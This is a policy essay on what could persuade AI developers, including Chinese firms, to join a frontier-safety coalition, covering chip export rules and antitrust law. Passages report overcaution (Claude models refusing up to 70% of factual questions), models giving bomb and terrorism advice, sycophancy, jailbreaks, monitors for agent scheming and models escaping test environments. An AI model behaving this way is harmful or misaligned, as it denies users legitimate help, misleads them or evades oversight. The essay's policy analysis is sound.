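
In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They tested models that were already public, through the standard developer API, and each company relaxed some of its external safety filters to allow the tests. The exercise therefore required much less trust than exchanging unreleased models would have.

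Anthropic's most labor-intensive test used an AI agent to hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models, and a second AI model to score them. Bowman and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse, giving detailed advice on planning terrorist attacks and making bombs, often after a simple request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

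OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which avoided some errors but made them less useful.

The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, then published both reports on 27 August. An outsider could read the same findings that day for free. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5, so some of the findings described models it was already replacing.

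The reports couldn't give an outsider a test of its own model. Bowman and colleagues argue that no single team can think of every useful test scenario, so a rival's tests can reveal problems a developer has missed. This is a real benefit of membership, but it takes work. If every member tests every other member's model, five members need 20 tests and six need 30. Each new member gives the others one more outside opinion and one more model to test.

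A developer can also have outsiders test its models without involving its rivals. After signing the Accord, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, the four firms may see source code, training data and unfinished models, which OpenAI would probably hesitate to show Anthropic or Google. A holdout could seek a similar arrangement without joining a coalition, although the best evaluators have limited time.

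### The AI Safety Fund

The four founders of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. It pays independent researchers to study the risks of frontier models and develop ways to test them. The Meridian Institute ran the Fund until June 2025, when the Institute announced it was closing and the Forum took over, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

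The Fund has made two rounds of grants. In the second, it gave more than $5 million to 11 organizations, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the projects. Apollo Research is building monitors that watch AI agents for signs of scheming, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. The Fund also supported the Virology Capability Test, which the *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) of the Frontier Model Forum lists among the Forum's achievements.

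Members pay into the Fund, and outsiders receive the grants. That makes sense for a public good, but it gives a holdout no reason to join, because a holdout can use the published results without contributing.

The Fund is also too small to influence a frontier developer. Its $10 million is less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A coalition could reserve grants for members' own safety teams, but large developers don't need the money, and reserving it would take it away from independent researchers.

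### Why a developer might join anyway

A paper may convey less than 80% of a method's value. Researchers know which approaches failed and which small choices made the method work, and they rarely write all of this down. If an outsider gets only 40% of the value from the paper, membership adds the other 60%, even without a publication delay.

How much a paper conveys depends on the method. A developer can copy a list of test questions almost perfectly, while a training technique may depend on hundreds of details. Even tests can be hard to run on another developer's models. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro because Anthropic's own tools didn't fully support the interface that model required, and it couldn't run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but wanted more standard tools. Direct help from another developer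 would be useful in such cases, and a coalition can easily reserve it for members.

Members also avoid duplicating work. If a set of safety tests costs $10 million to build and five developers split the cost equally, each saves $8 million. That is 8% of annual revenue for a laboratory that earns $100 million a year, but little more than an hour's revenue for a developer that earns $55 billion a year. A small laboratory might accept a fairly strict constraint to save that much, provided the coalition doesn't publish the tests. If the coalition does publish them, the laboratory can wait, use them for free, and save the full $10 million.

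Influence over standards could attract large developers too. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modeled on the body that US brokerage firms use to regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027.

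The planners had not settled the membership rules. 李 (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that they didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first evaluations, but that the standards could apply to those companies later if their models became capable enough. A developer that expects to face these standards has good reason to want a say in them.

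The Forum already offers its members this kind of influence. Its scale for rating cyber jailbreaks combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Anyone can use the scale, and the Forum invited public comments until 21 December 2026, but it will review them in consultation with its members, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Such a scale could matter a lot in a dispute like the one over Fable 5.

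Smaller companies also seem willing to join groups that write guidelines. The Open Secure AI Alliance had more than 120 members when it proposed guidelines in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Only a few of those members can be frontier developers. Membership may require very little of them, though, so the alliance's size doesn't show that they would accept a serious constraint.

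A coalition can easily withhold seats on a standards body from nonmembers, and it could do so while still publishing every safety method it develops. That would probably attract more holdouts than keeping the methods secret, and it wouldn't leave outsiders' models less safe. Antitrust law may limit what competitors can agree on, however. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that a lawsuit already accuses four developers of conspiring to slow their products' improvement.

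### Research that also makes models more capable

Holdouts would be much more interested in research that also improves their products. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures make a model more capable, while others work only with advanced capabilities.

In the 2025 exercise, for example, OpenAI concluded that models trained to reason before answering tended to do best across the safety tests, although reasoning didn't help in every case. The same training makes models better at difficult tasks in general. A coalition that shared its best reasoning methods might make members' models safer, but it would also help them build more powerful ones.

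In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, a member could draw the other firm into a halt by sharing a finding that speeds development, but the halt would then slow only the member. Using the earlier illustrative values, suppose the finding puts the member one month ahead. Access to it would be worth about 5% of profit to the other firm, which is also about what that firm would lose by joining a one-month halt. The month gained from the finding would cancel the month lost to the halt, leaving the other firm as far along as if it had neither stopped nor learned anything.

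Secrecy is easier to justify for safety research that also advances AI capabilities than for pure safety research, because publishing it would speed up every developer. But if the coalition shares the research only with its members, it speeds them up and gives them a lead over everyone else. Rivals that fear being left behind may race harder.

A coalition that wants to slow development should therefore not offer such findings in exchange for joining. One that mainly wants members to accept testing might still offer the findings, but the models it tests would then become more dangerous sooner. It would at least need to ensure that testing kept up with the models, and that new members could protect the findings from theft before receiving them.

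## What could bring Chinese developers in

Most of the benefits discussed so far come from the US government or American companies. A Chinese developer often can't accept them without a license from Washington, and it may also need Beijing's approval. A Chinese company therefore may not be free to accept an offer that would win over Meta.

### What Chinese developers have signed

Zhipu, a Beijing developer now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.AI, two smaller Chinese developers, signed later.

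A domestic pledge attracted more companies. In December 2024, 17 signed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese group with close ties to the industry ministry. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to make a team responsible for safety, test models by trying to make them misbehave, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models' abilities and limits, and do safety research. These promises are more general than the Seoul commitments and don't require a company to say at what level of risk it would stop developing a model.

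The alliance issued an expanded version in July 2025. That month, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which hadn't signed the Seoul commitments, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk framework that does set thresholds. So at least one Chinese developer did what the commitments call for without joining a coalition.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had not signed the Seoul commitments by November 2026, and the EU Code's list of signatories included no large Chinese developer that September. None of the three is known to have given a foreign government a model to test before release. All three have published the weights of leading models, so a coalition would care most about what they check before publication.

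Beijing could require developers to test whether their models help with weapons or cyberattacks. Since 2023, developers have had to register public chatbots with China's internet regulator and test them, mainly for forbidden content, and the government could add the new tests to this process. A foreign coalition might get further by persuading Beijing than by recruiting companies one at a time.

### What Zhipu got for signing

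The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, eight months after the company signed at Seoul. Selling American technology to a listed company requires a license, which officials normally refuse. The department said Zhipu's research helped modernize China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

Zhipu got some publicity from signing and became the first Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments. Signing isn't known to have brought it any chips, customers or help with testing, and it didn't keep the company off the Entity List, though nobody had promised that it would.

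Zhipu didn't give much in return either. In March 2025, a month after the Seoul deadline, METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks, and Zhipu was not among them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded it D−, the same as Alibaba Cloud, which never signed. The case is a poor test of whether a valuable benefit could persuade a developer to accept real restraint, because neither was offered. But Zhipu's experience gives other Chinese developers no reason to sign the next pledge.

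The listing also reduced Washington's leverage. The company already can't buy American chips, so another threat to withhold them would have little effect. It did well enough without them to sell shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

Officials could still offer to take a company off the list, but removal requires a unanimous vote by a committee of several departments, and a safety audit wouldn't resolve an allegation about military research. A license for one use, such as renting chips to run safety tests, would be easier to grant.

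### What chips China can get in late 2026

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider such sales case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) gives the conditions:

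- The sales must not reduce the supply available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the quantity that US customers buy for domestic use.
- Buyers must follow export compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the US must test the chips' performance and security.
- Chips that pass through the US on their way to China face a 25% tariff.

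None of these conditions concerns the models a buyer will train. Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and no report suggests that it asked any of them for a safety framework. It could have exchanged its approval for a safety commitment, but it took a tariff instead.

The better Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed on 20 November that the H200 was still the best chip China could license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s.

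Beijing limits imports of Nvidia's H200 because it wants companies to use Chinese chips. Financial Express reported that about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending approval to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

Nvidia then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason, and that Jensen Huang, the loudest advocate of these sales, had lost his job as chief executive a week earlier. A Chinese developer can therefore get an H200 only if Washington licenses it, Nvidia ships it and Beijing allows its import.

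Chinese companies couldn't buy the most advanced chips, but until recently it appeared that they could legally rent them through data centers in countries such as Malaysia, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November closes most of this route and formally rescinds the unenforced chip rule of January 2025. Sellers now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s or H200s.

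How much that allows depends on what a developer wants to do. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed.

| Number of chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| 750, the most a data center can offer without a license | 13 months |
| 10,000, as several Chinese companies have received | 29 days |
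| 600,000, the stock in Hong Kong | 12 hours |

Nobody would train a model on the whole Hong Kong stock at once, but the other two rows matter for a coalition. The new rule makes it slow to train a large model on chips rented from one data center. It doesn't slow down a company that already owns 10,000 H200s, so chip buyers have to agree to safety terms before delivery.

Some developers may already have better chips than the H200. US officials have claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained models on Blackwell chips that they weren't allowed to have. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of Chinese models' published weights, which found numerical patterns that suggest the same. A company that can get Blackwells illegally won't give up much for a license to buy H200s.

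### Inducements other than chips

| Inducement | Who could offer it | What stands in the way | Who decides in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign markets | The European Commission and other governments | Data-protection orders; bans on Chinese models in government | Mostly the company |
| Certification | Private certification bodies | No general ban | The company |
| Joint testing | CAISI, AISI or a neutral institute | Secrecy and export rules on both sides | Beijing, in practice |
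| Incident channel | The US government | No known legal barrier | Beijing |
| Standing in international bodies | Summit hosts, the UN, standards bodies | US opposition to global rules | Beijing for official bodies, the company for industry groups |

A Chinese developer that sells in Europe has to obey the AI Act and can already sign the EU Code without US approval. If the Commission supervises signatories more lightly, signing would benefit DeepSeek as much as Mistral. But signing might require a developer to send internal documents to the AI Office. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and it isn't clear whether the AI Office counts as one. The Chinese government could settle this by announcing in advance that it permits such disclosures.

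The Code also wouldn't remove the barriers that have hurt Chinese developers most. Italy's data-protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 because of how the company handled personal data. The US agencies that keep DeepSeek off their devices object to where the company is based, which no safety commitment can change.

A certificate has a similar weakness. Any Chinese company can hire an auditor to certify it under ISO/IEC 42001, and cautious customers in Southeast Asia or the Gulf might value that. But a customer that fears Chinese access to its data can download an open model and run it on its own servers, which protects the data better than a certificate would. Certification is more valuable to a company like Alibaba, which sells cloud services abroad, than to one that mainly publishes model weights.

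Joint testing offers a developer little once its model is public. In 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's models without the company's help, since anyone could download them. Cooperation would add something only before release, when the developer can still fix a flaw. An American tester might break export rules by telling a Chinese company exactly how its model could help build a weapon. Beijing is also unlikely to let a US agency examine an unreleased Chinese model. A neutral host such as Singapore could reduce Beijing's reluctance, and the testers could begin with less sensitive dangers, such as a model escaping from its test environment.

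An incident channel, through which one government warns the other of an AI accident, is a bad inducement because withholding early warnings is too dangerous.

China's government wants standing in international bodies, but it is also building its own. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Because China can lead its own bodies, a seat in a US-led one is worth less to it. The US could instead offer China a share in writing the tests that all members must use, which it can't get by founding a rival body.

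### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments already have a place to discuss these offers. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit that month, they agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" while the Chinese State Council calls it AI.

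Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first meeting, and the governments scheduled the next for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Comparing methods in this way would fall far short of testing each other's models.

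Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. During the same visit, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so a treaty looks unlikely while he is president.

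A narrower bargain is easier to imagine, because the dialogue and the chip controls involve some of the same people. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule on rented chips. Bessent's department therefore helps decide what China can get and also leads the safety talks. Nothing suggests that he has offered to trade one for the other, and he has said that competition over AI doesn't affect the military understanding.

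Beijing wants relief from the controls. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said China needs to "stop this spiral" of new controls. A promise not to tighten the rules for a year might be worth more to Beijing than 600,000 chips it hasn't let in, and would send no new computing power to China. But China can make threats of its own, such as limiting rare earth exports, and may prefer that to accepting safety terms.

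### Trading access for a treaty

The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* sets out how the US could use such offers deliberately. In strategic benefit-sharing, one state gives others some of the gains from advanced AI in return for commitments on how they develop it. The essay distinguishes this from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the giver. Giving money or monitored access to a model is normally benefit-sharing, while giving unmonitored access to the best American models, or a real vote on how the US deploys them, would be power-sharing.

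The US could keep a benefit from becoming power in several ways. It could offer models that are one to three generations old, or narrow ones for tasks such as medicine. It could let foreigners use a model over the internet without giving them its weights, then watch what they do, slow the model down or cut them off. It could also provide computing power that only runs existing models and can't train new ones. (The monitoring would also have to catch attempts at distillation.)

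The H200 sales follow this approach only in part. The chip is two generations behind Nvidia's best, but buyers can train whatever they like on it and the seller can't switch it off.

According to *Sharing the AI Windfall*, benefits alone probably would not persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. China would have to give up its own program and depend on an American promise to share the benefits, which the US could break once its technology was far enough ahead. Only a share of power might be enough, and the US would be very reluctant to give that.

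Treaty proposals differ widely in what they would require China to give up. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these proposals and found thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips would reach the lowest threshold in about four minutes and the highest in a month. The lowest would cover almost every serious developer in China, while the highest would cover only those near the frontier. Scholefield and colleagues propose that AI safety institutes from different countries audit models above a threshold and have the authority to pause their development.

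A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues comes closest to Nordhaus's climate club. An international body would certify whole countries. Members would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialized chips. Beijing would then have to weigh the burden of oversight against the loss of export markets. Losing those markets would be a much larger penalty than losing any chip license, but only if the US, the EU and several other big importers joined first. The import ban would also hurt those members' own consumers.

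The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would require much more. A coalition led by the US and China would limit the scale of AI training, ban research that leads toward superintelligence, and enforce both by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them. People could keep using existing AI applications. China would be a founder, and its main reward would be that American developers stop too. In club theory terms, the treaty removes the gain from staying out, so it needs few inducements to join. MIRI concedes that the political will for it doesn't exist.

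### Would access give lasting leverage?

Critics of such a trade mainly object that chips make a rival stronger and that nobody may be able to check whether it keeps its side of the bargain. Supporters reply that access the US can withdraw gives China something to lose.

That reply is weak for chips that China buys but much stronger for chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. The operator can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and can switch them off within a day. Oddly, the US licensed sales to China during 2026, then restricted rentals at the end of the year.

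How well the threat works also depends on how long China needs foreign chips. Suppose that rented access is worth $100 million a year to a developer and the safety terms cost it $60 million. If it secretly ignores the terms, it saves the $60 million until someone notices, then loses access for good. Let it discount future income at 15% a year. Assume too that discovery and the arrival of equally good Chinese chips each have a constant chance of happening at any time. Keeping the terms then pays only if discovery takes no longer, on average, than this:

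| Average time until Chinese chips are as good | Longest average time to discovery |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.7 years |
| 5 years | 1.9 years |
| 2 years | 1.0 year |

Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", though he has a political interest in saying so. If he is right, fairly slow inspection would be enough, but if they are two years behind, inspectors would have to be quick. The evidence about Blackwell chips came to light only after the developers had published their models. It is therefore safer to bargain over terms that an outsider can check directly, such as a completed test before weights go online, than over a promise not to train in secret.

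The objection about strengthening a rival is harder to answer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer that trails adds no danger until it catches up, so a coalition that gave it chips to make it join could create the problem it was trying to prevent. Allowing the chips to be used only for serving customers wouldn't solve this, because, as with federal sites, the developer could then use its other chips for training. However, the model leaves out misuse. A trailing developer that publishes weights without safeguards can help criminals today, so its restraint is valuable even if it never catches up. This is a reason to offer Chinese developers a small amount of computing power in exchange for careful release, and to leave limits on training to an agreement that also binds American developers.

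The November rule provides a way to try it. Data centers that already supply Chinese companies above the limit must get a license by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department could grant licenses to data centers whose Chinese customers let an outside evaluator test each model before they publish it. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", so some companies would presumably consider the offer.

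Chinese developers would also ask how long a license would last. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing power wasn't subject to its export rules, and it supported a bill to extend its authority. It now claims that supplying chips for such rentals has been illegal since 2023. A developer that has seen the rules change retroactively won't accept a permanent constraint in exchange for a license that could be revoked next month. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends small, reversible steps for parties that distrust each other. A first license could cover one model and six months of computing, with a published renewal date, so that neither side would lose much if the other broke the agreement.

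## How exclusive benefits can protect incumbents

Anthropic's chief executive proposed a slowdown in September 2026. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, called it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Some smaller Western developers have a similar complaint. A members-only benefit puts pressure on holdouts, but it puts the same pressure on start-ups that want to join and can't afford to.

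Established developers can gain from exclusive benefits in three ways. The fixed costs of membership are a greater burden for small firms, members can write entry terms that favor themselves, and regulators can come to depend on members.

### Fixed costs

Suppose membership requires a safety program that costs $10 million a year, whatever the developer's size. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million.

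David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, raised this objection in late 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. He said big laboratories can absorb the costs of complying, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

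His point about custom models is stronger. If each model needs a $1 million assessment and every adapted version counts as a new model, a small firm that adapts open models for 40 customers pays $40 million, while a large developer with three releases a year pays $3 million.

Revenue is a misleading measure of what a start-up can afford if it trains a frontier model from scratch. Training runs already cost up to $200 million a few years ago, so investors who can pay for one can probably find another $10 million. The program is therefore a minor barrier for these start-ups but a major one for firms that adapt other companies' models. Some costs of this kind will soon be compulsory. According to *United States*, Tam's overview of AI laws, Illinois has introduced annual independent audits that start in 2028.

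### Entry terms that suit the members

Critics have called the White House Accord too weak and also a barrier to competitors, and it can be both. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentator's newsletter, argues that every signatory already operates the controls the Accord describes, so complying takes them almost no extra work. If Congress later wrote those controls into law, mid-sized and open-weight developers would have to build them from scratch.

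The Accord is already being applied to companies that never signed it. In a memo published on 3 December 2026 on how companies should handle AI, the Justice Department cited the Accord and said it expects industry to have rigorous internal controls (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

A membership term can look neutral and still exclude a whole group of developers. For example, a coalition might require members to be able to cut off dangerous users. A company that serves its model over the internet can do that easily, but an open-weight developer can't, because users run their own copies. The requirement may be justified, but companies that sell closed models would profit from it even if it weren't, so outsiders have reason to doubt those companies when they defend it.

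Those companies have a lead to protect. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the best closed American ones. In the same article, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says many of the views about safety are "very genuinely held" but that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats".

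### Why regulators side with the regulated

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because the gains go to a few firms while the costs are spread over many people. Suppose a rule that keeps out new developers makes each of 100 million subscribers pay $10 more a year. If five developers share that $1 billion equally, each has $200 million a year at stake. They would have good reason to hire lobbyists, while a subscriber would have little reason to study AI policy to save $10.

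Stigler also explained why an industry may prefer limits on new competitors over a cash subsidy. The subsidy would attract new firms until little was left for each. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938. A coalition that divides a fixed supply of chips has the same problem, because each new member leaves fewer chips for the others.

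A regulator can also become dependent on developers without any lobbying. CAISI, the US testing center, relies on developers to hand over their models voluntarily. If it treated a developer harshly, that developer might hand over its next model later or with less technical help.

Research on capture in AI policy mostly shows what experts fear. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 direct advocacy, 10 influence over academics and nine control of information. Their main concern was that capture would lead to absent or weak regulation, or to rules that favor some goals over others. They were less worried about strict rules that shut out competitors. The interviews are some evidence of how companies exert influence, but they can't show how often companies succeed.

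US officials acted independently of AI developers in 2026. They forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and in September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) disclosed an investigation of several developers. AI Central reports that the FTC plans to compel testimony from executives and from METR, which audited some of the incidents. The power to compel evidence makes an agency much less dependent on developers' goodwill.

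### The accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent advocate of open models, similarly accused companies of using dubious studies to scare people so that regulation would wipe out open-source models.

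Amodei answered Sacks within about a week. He pointed out that California's frontier AI law, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers.

This answers the concern about fixed costs well, at least for that law. It doesn't settle whether large companies write the rules to suit themselves, since a rule can spare every start-up and still favor one large developer over another. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favor start-ups that buy its models over those that train competing ones.

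The accusation returned when Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver in September 2026. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". (Gomez has commercial interests too, as LeCun's employer did.)

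Whether Amodei's waiting period would protect incumbents depends on which developers it covers. If open-weight developers are four months behind and the rule covers only the leaders, a wait of 60 to 90 days would let the open-weight developers close half to three quarters of the gap. If everyone has to wait, the leaders keep their lead. Incumbents therefore have a selfish reason to want a universal rule, but anyone who sincerely wants to slow AI down also has reason to want one.

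### What competitors may share

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts treat price fixing and similar deals as illegal per se, without considering justifications. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

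Safety may not count as a benefit to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks that, under this ruling, courts arguably can't excuse a loss of competition on safety grounds.

The table gives a rough ranking based on Felstead and on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

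| What developers share or agree on | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, attack patterns, incident reports | Low | Technical facts that reveal no prices or plans |
| Joint tests of public models | Low | Each company still decides what to sell |
| Joint tests of unreleased models | Uncertain | Rivals learn about capabilities and release plans |
| Safety standards | Depends on the terms | A standard can exclude a rival's product |
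| Release dates, training budgets | High | Companies normally compete on these |
| A joint pause | Highest | A court could see it as an agreement to limit output |

In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, which supports the first row. An agreement among companies to slow down together is at the other extreme and carries serious antitrust risk, although any company may slow down by itself.

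On 18 September 2026, four subscribers filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California, alleging such an agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that when Amodei's rivals endorsed his essay, the companies agreed to slow development, and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Public praise for a rival's essay seems weak evidence of a binding deal, but the potential damages are large because private plaintiffs can claim three times their loss. If 20 million subscribers each lost $20, the companies would owe $1.2 billion.

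The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can reduce this danger for joint research. It requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss, $400 million in this example. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a pause.

### When excluding a competitor is illegal

Companies can usually choose whom they work with. Several Supreme Court cases show when a group of competitors loses some of that freedom:

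- **St. Louis railroads, 1912.** A group of railroads controlled the city's bridges and terminals. The Court required them to admit other railroads on reasonable terms.
- **Associated Press, 1945.** The news agency's bylaws let members make it harder for competing newspapers to join. The Court upheld an order that stopped members from considering this competition when they decided on an application.
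- **Northwest Wholesale Stationers, 1985.** A buying cooperative expelled a member. The Court refused to condemn this automatically, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something essential for competing.
- **Allied Tube, 1988.** Makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with about 230 people to vote down plastic conduit. The Court held that antitrust law applied, even though many governments turned the association's code into law.

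By these standards, a shared collection of jailbreaks is probably safe to reserve for members, because an outsider can find attacks on its own model. A certificate that every large bank demands is riskier, and so is a joint arrangement that controls most of the chip supply.

Single-company programs are harder to classify. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model to find security flaws. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports an argument that the consortium could violate the Sherman Act. Anthropic is generally free to choose its own customers, so the case against it would be stronger if rival developers had agreed on whom to leave out.

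The Accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites the law firm Crowell & Moring for the view that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The conduit case suggests that the six companies would risk a lawsuit if they met without open-weight developers and wrote a standard that only closed models could meet.

Antitrust law offers outsiders little help when the government supplies the benefit, because it restrains companies but generally doesn't apply to an act of Congress or the lobbying that produced it. A start-up that could sue a private coalition for unfairly excluding it might have no remedy against a statute with the same terms.

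### Exemption or guidance

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI said it didn't need to wait for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that on 17 September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer but said none had asked. By 7 October, companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

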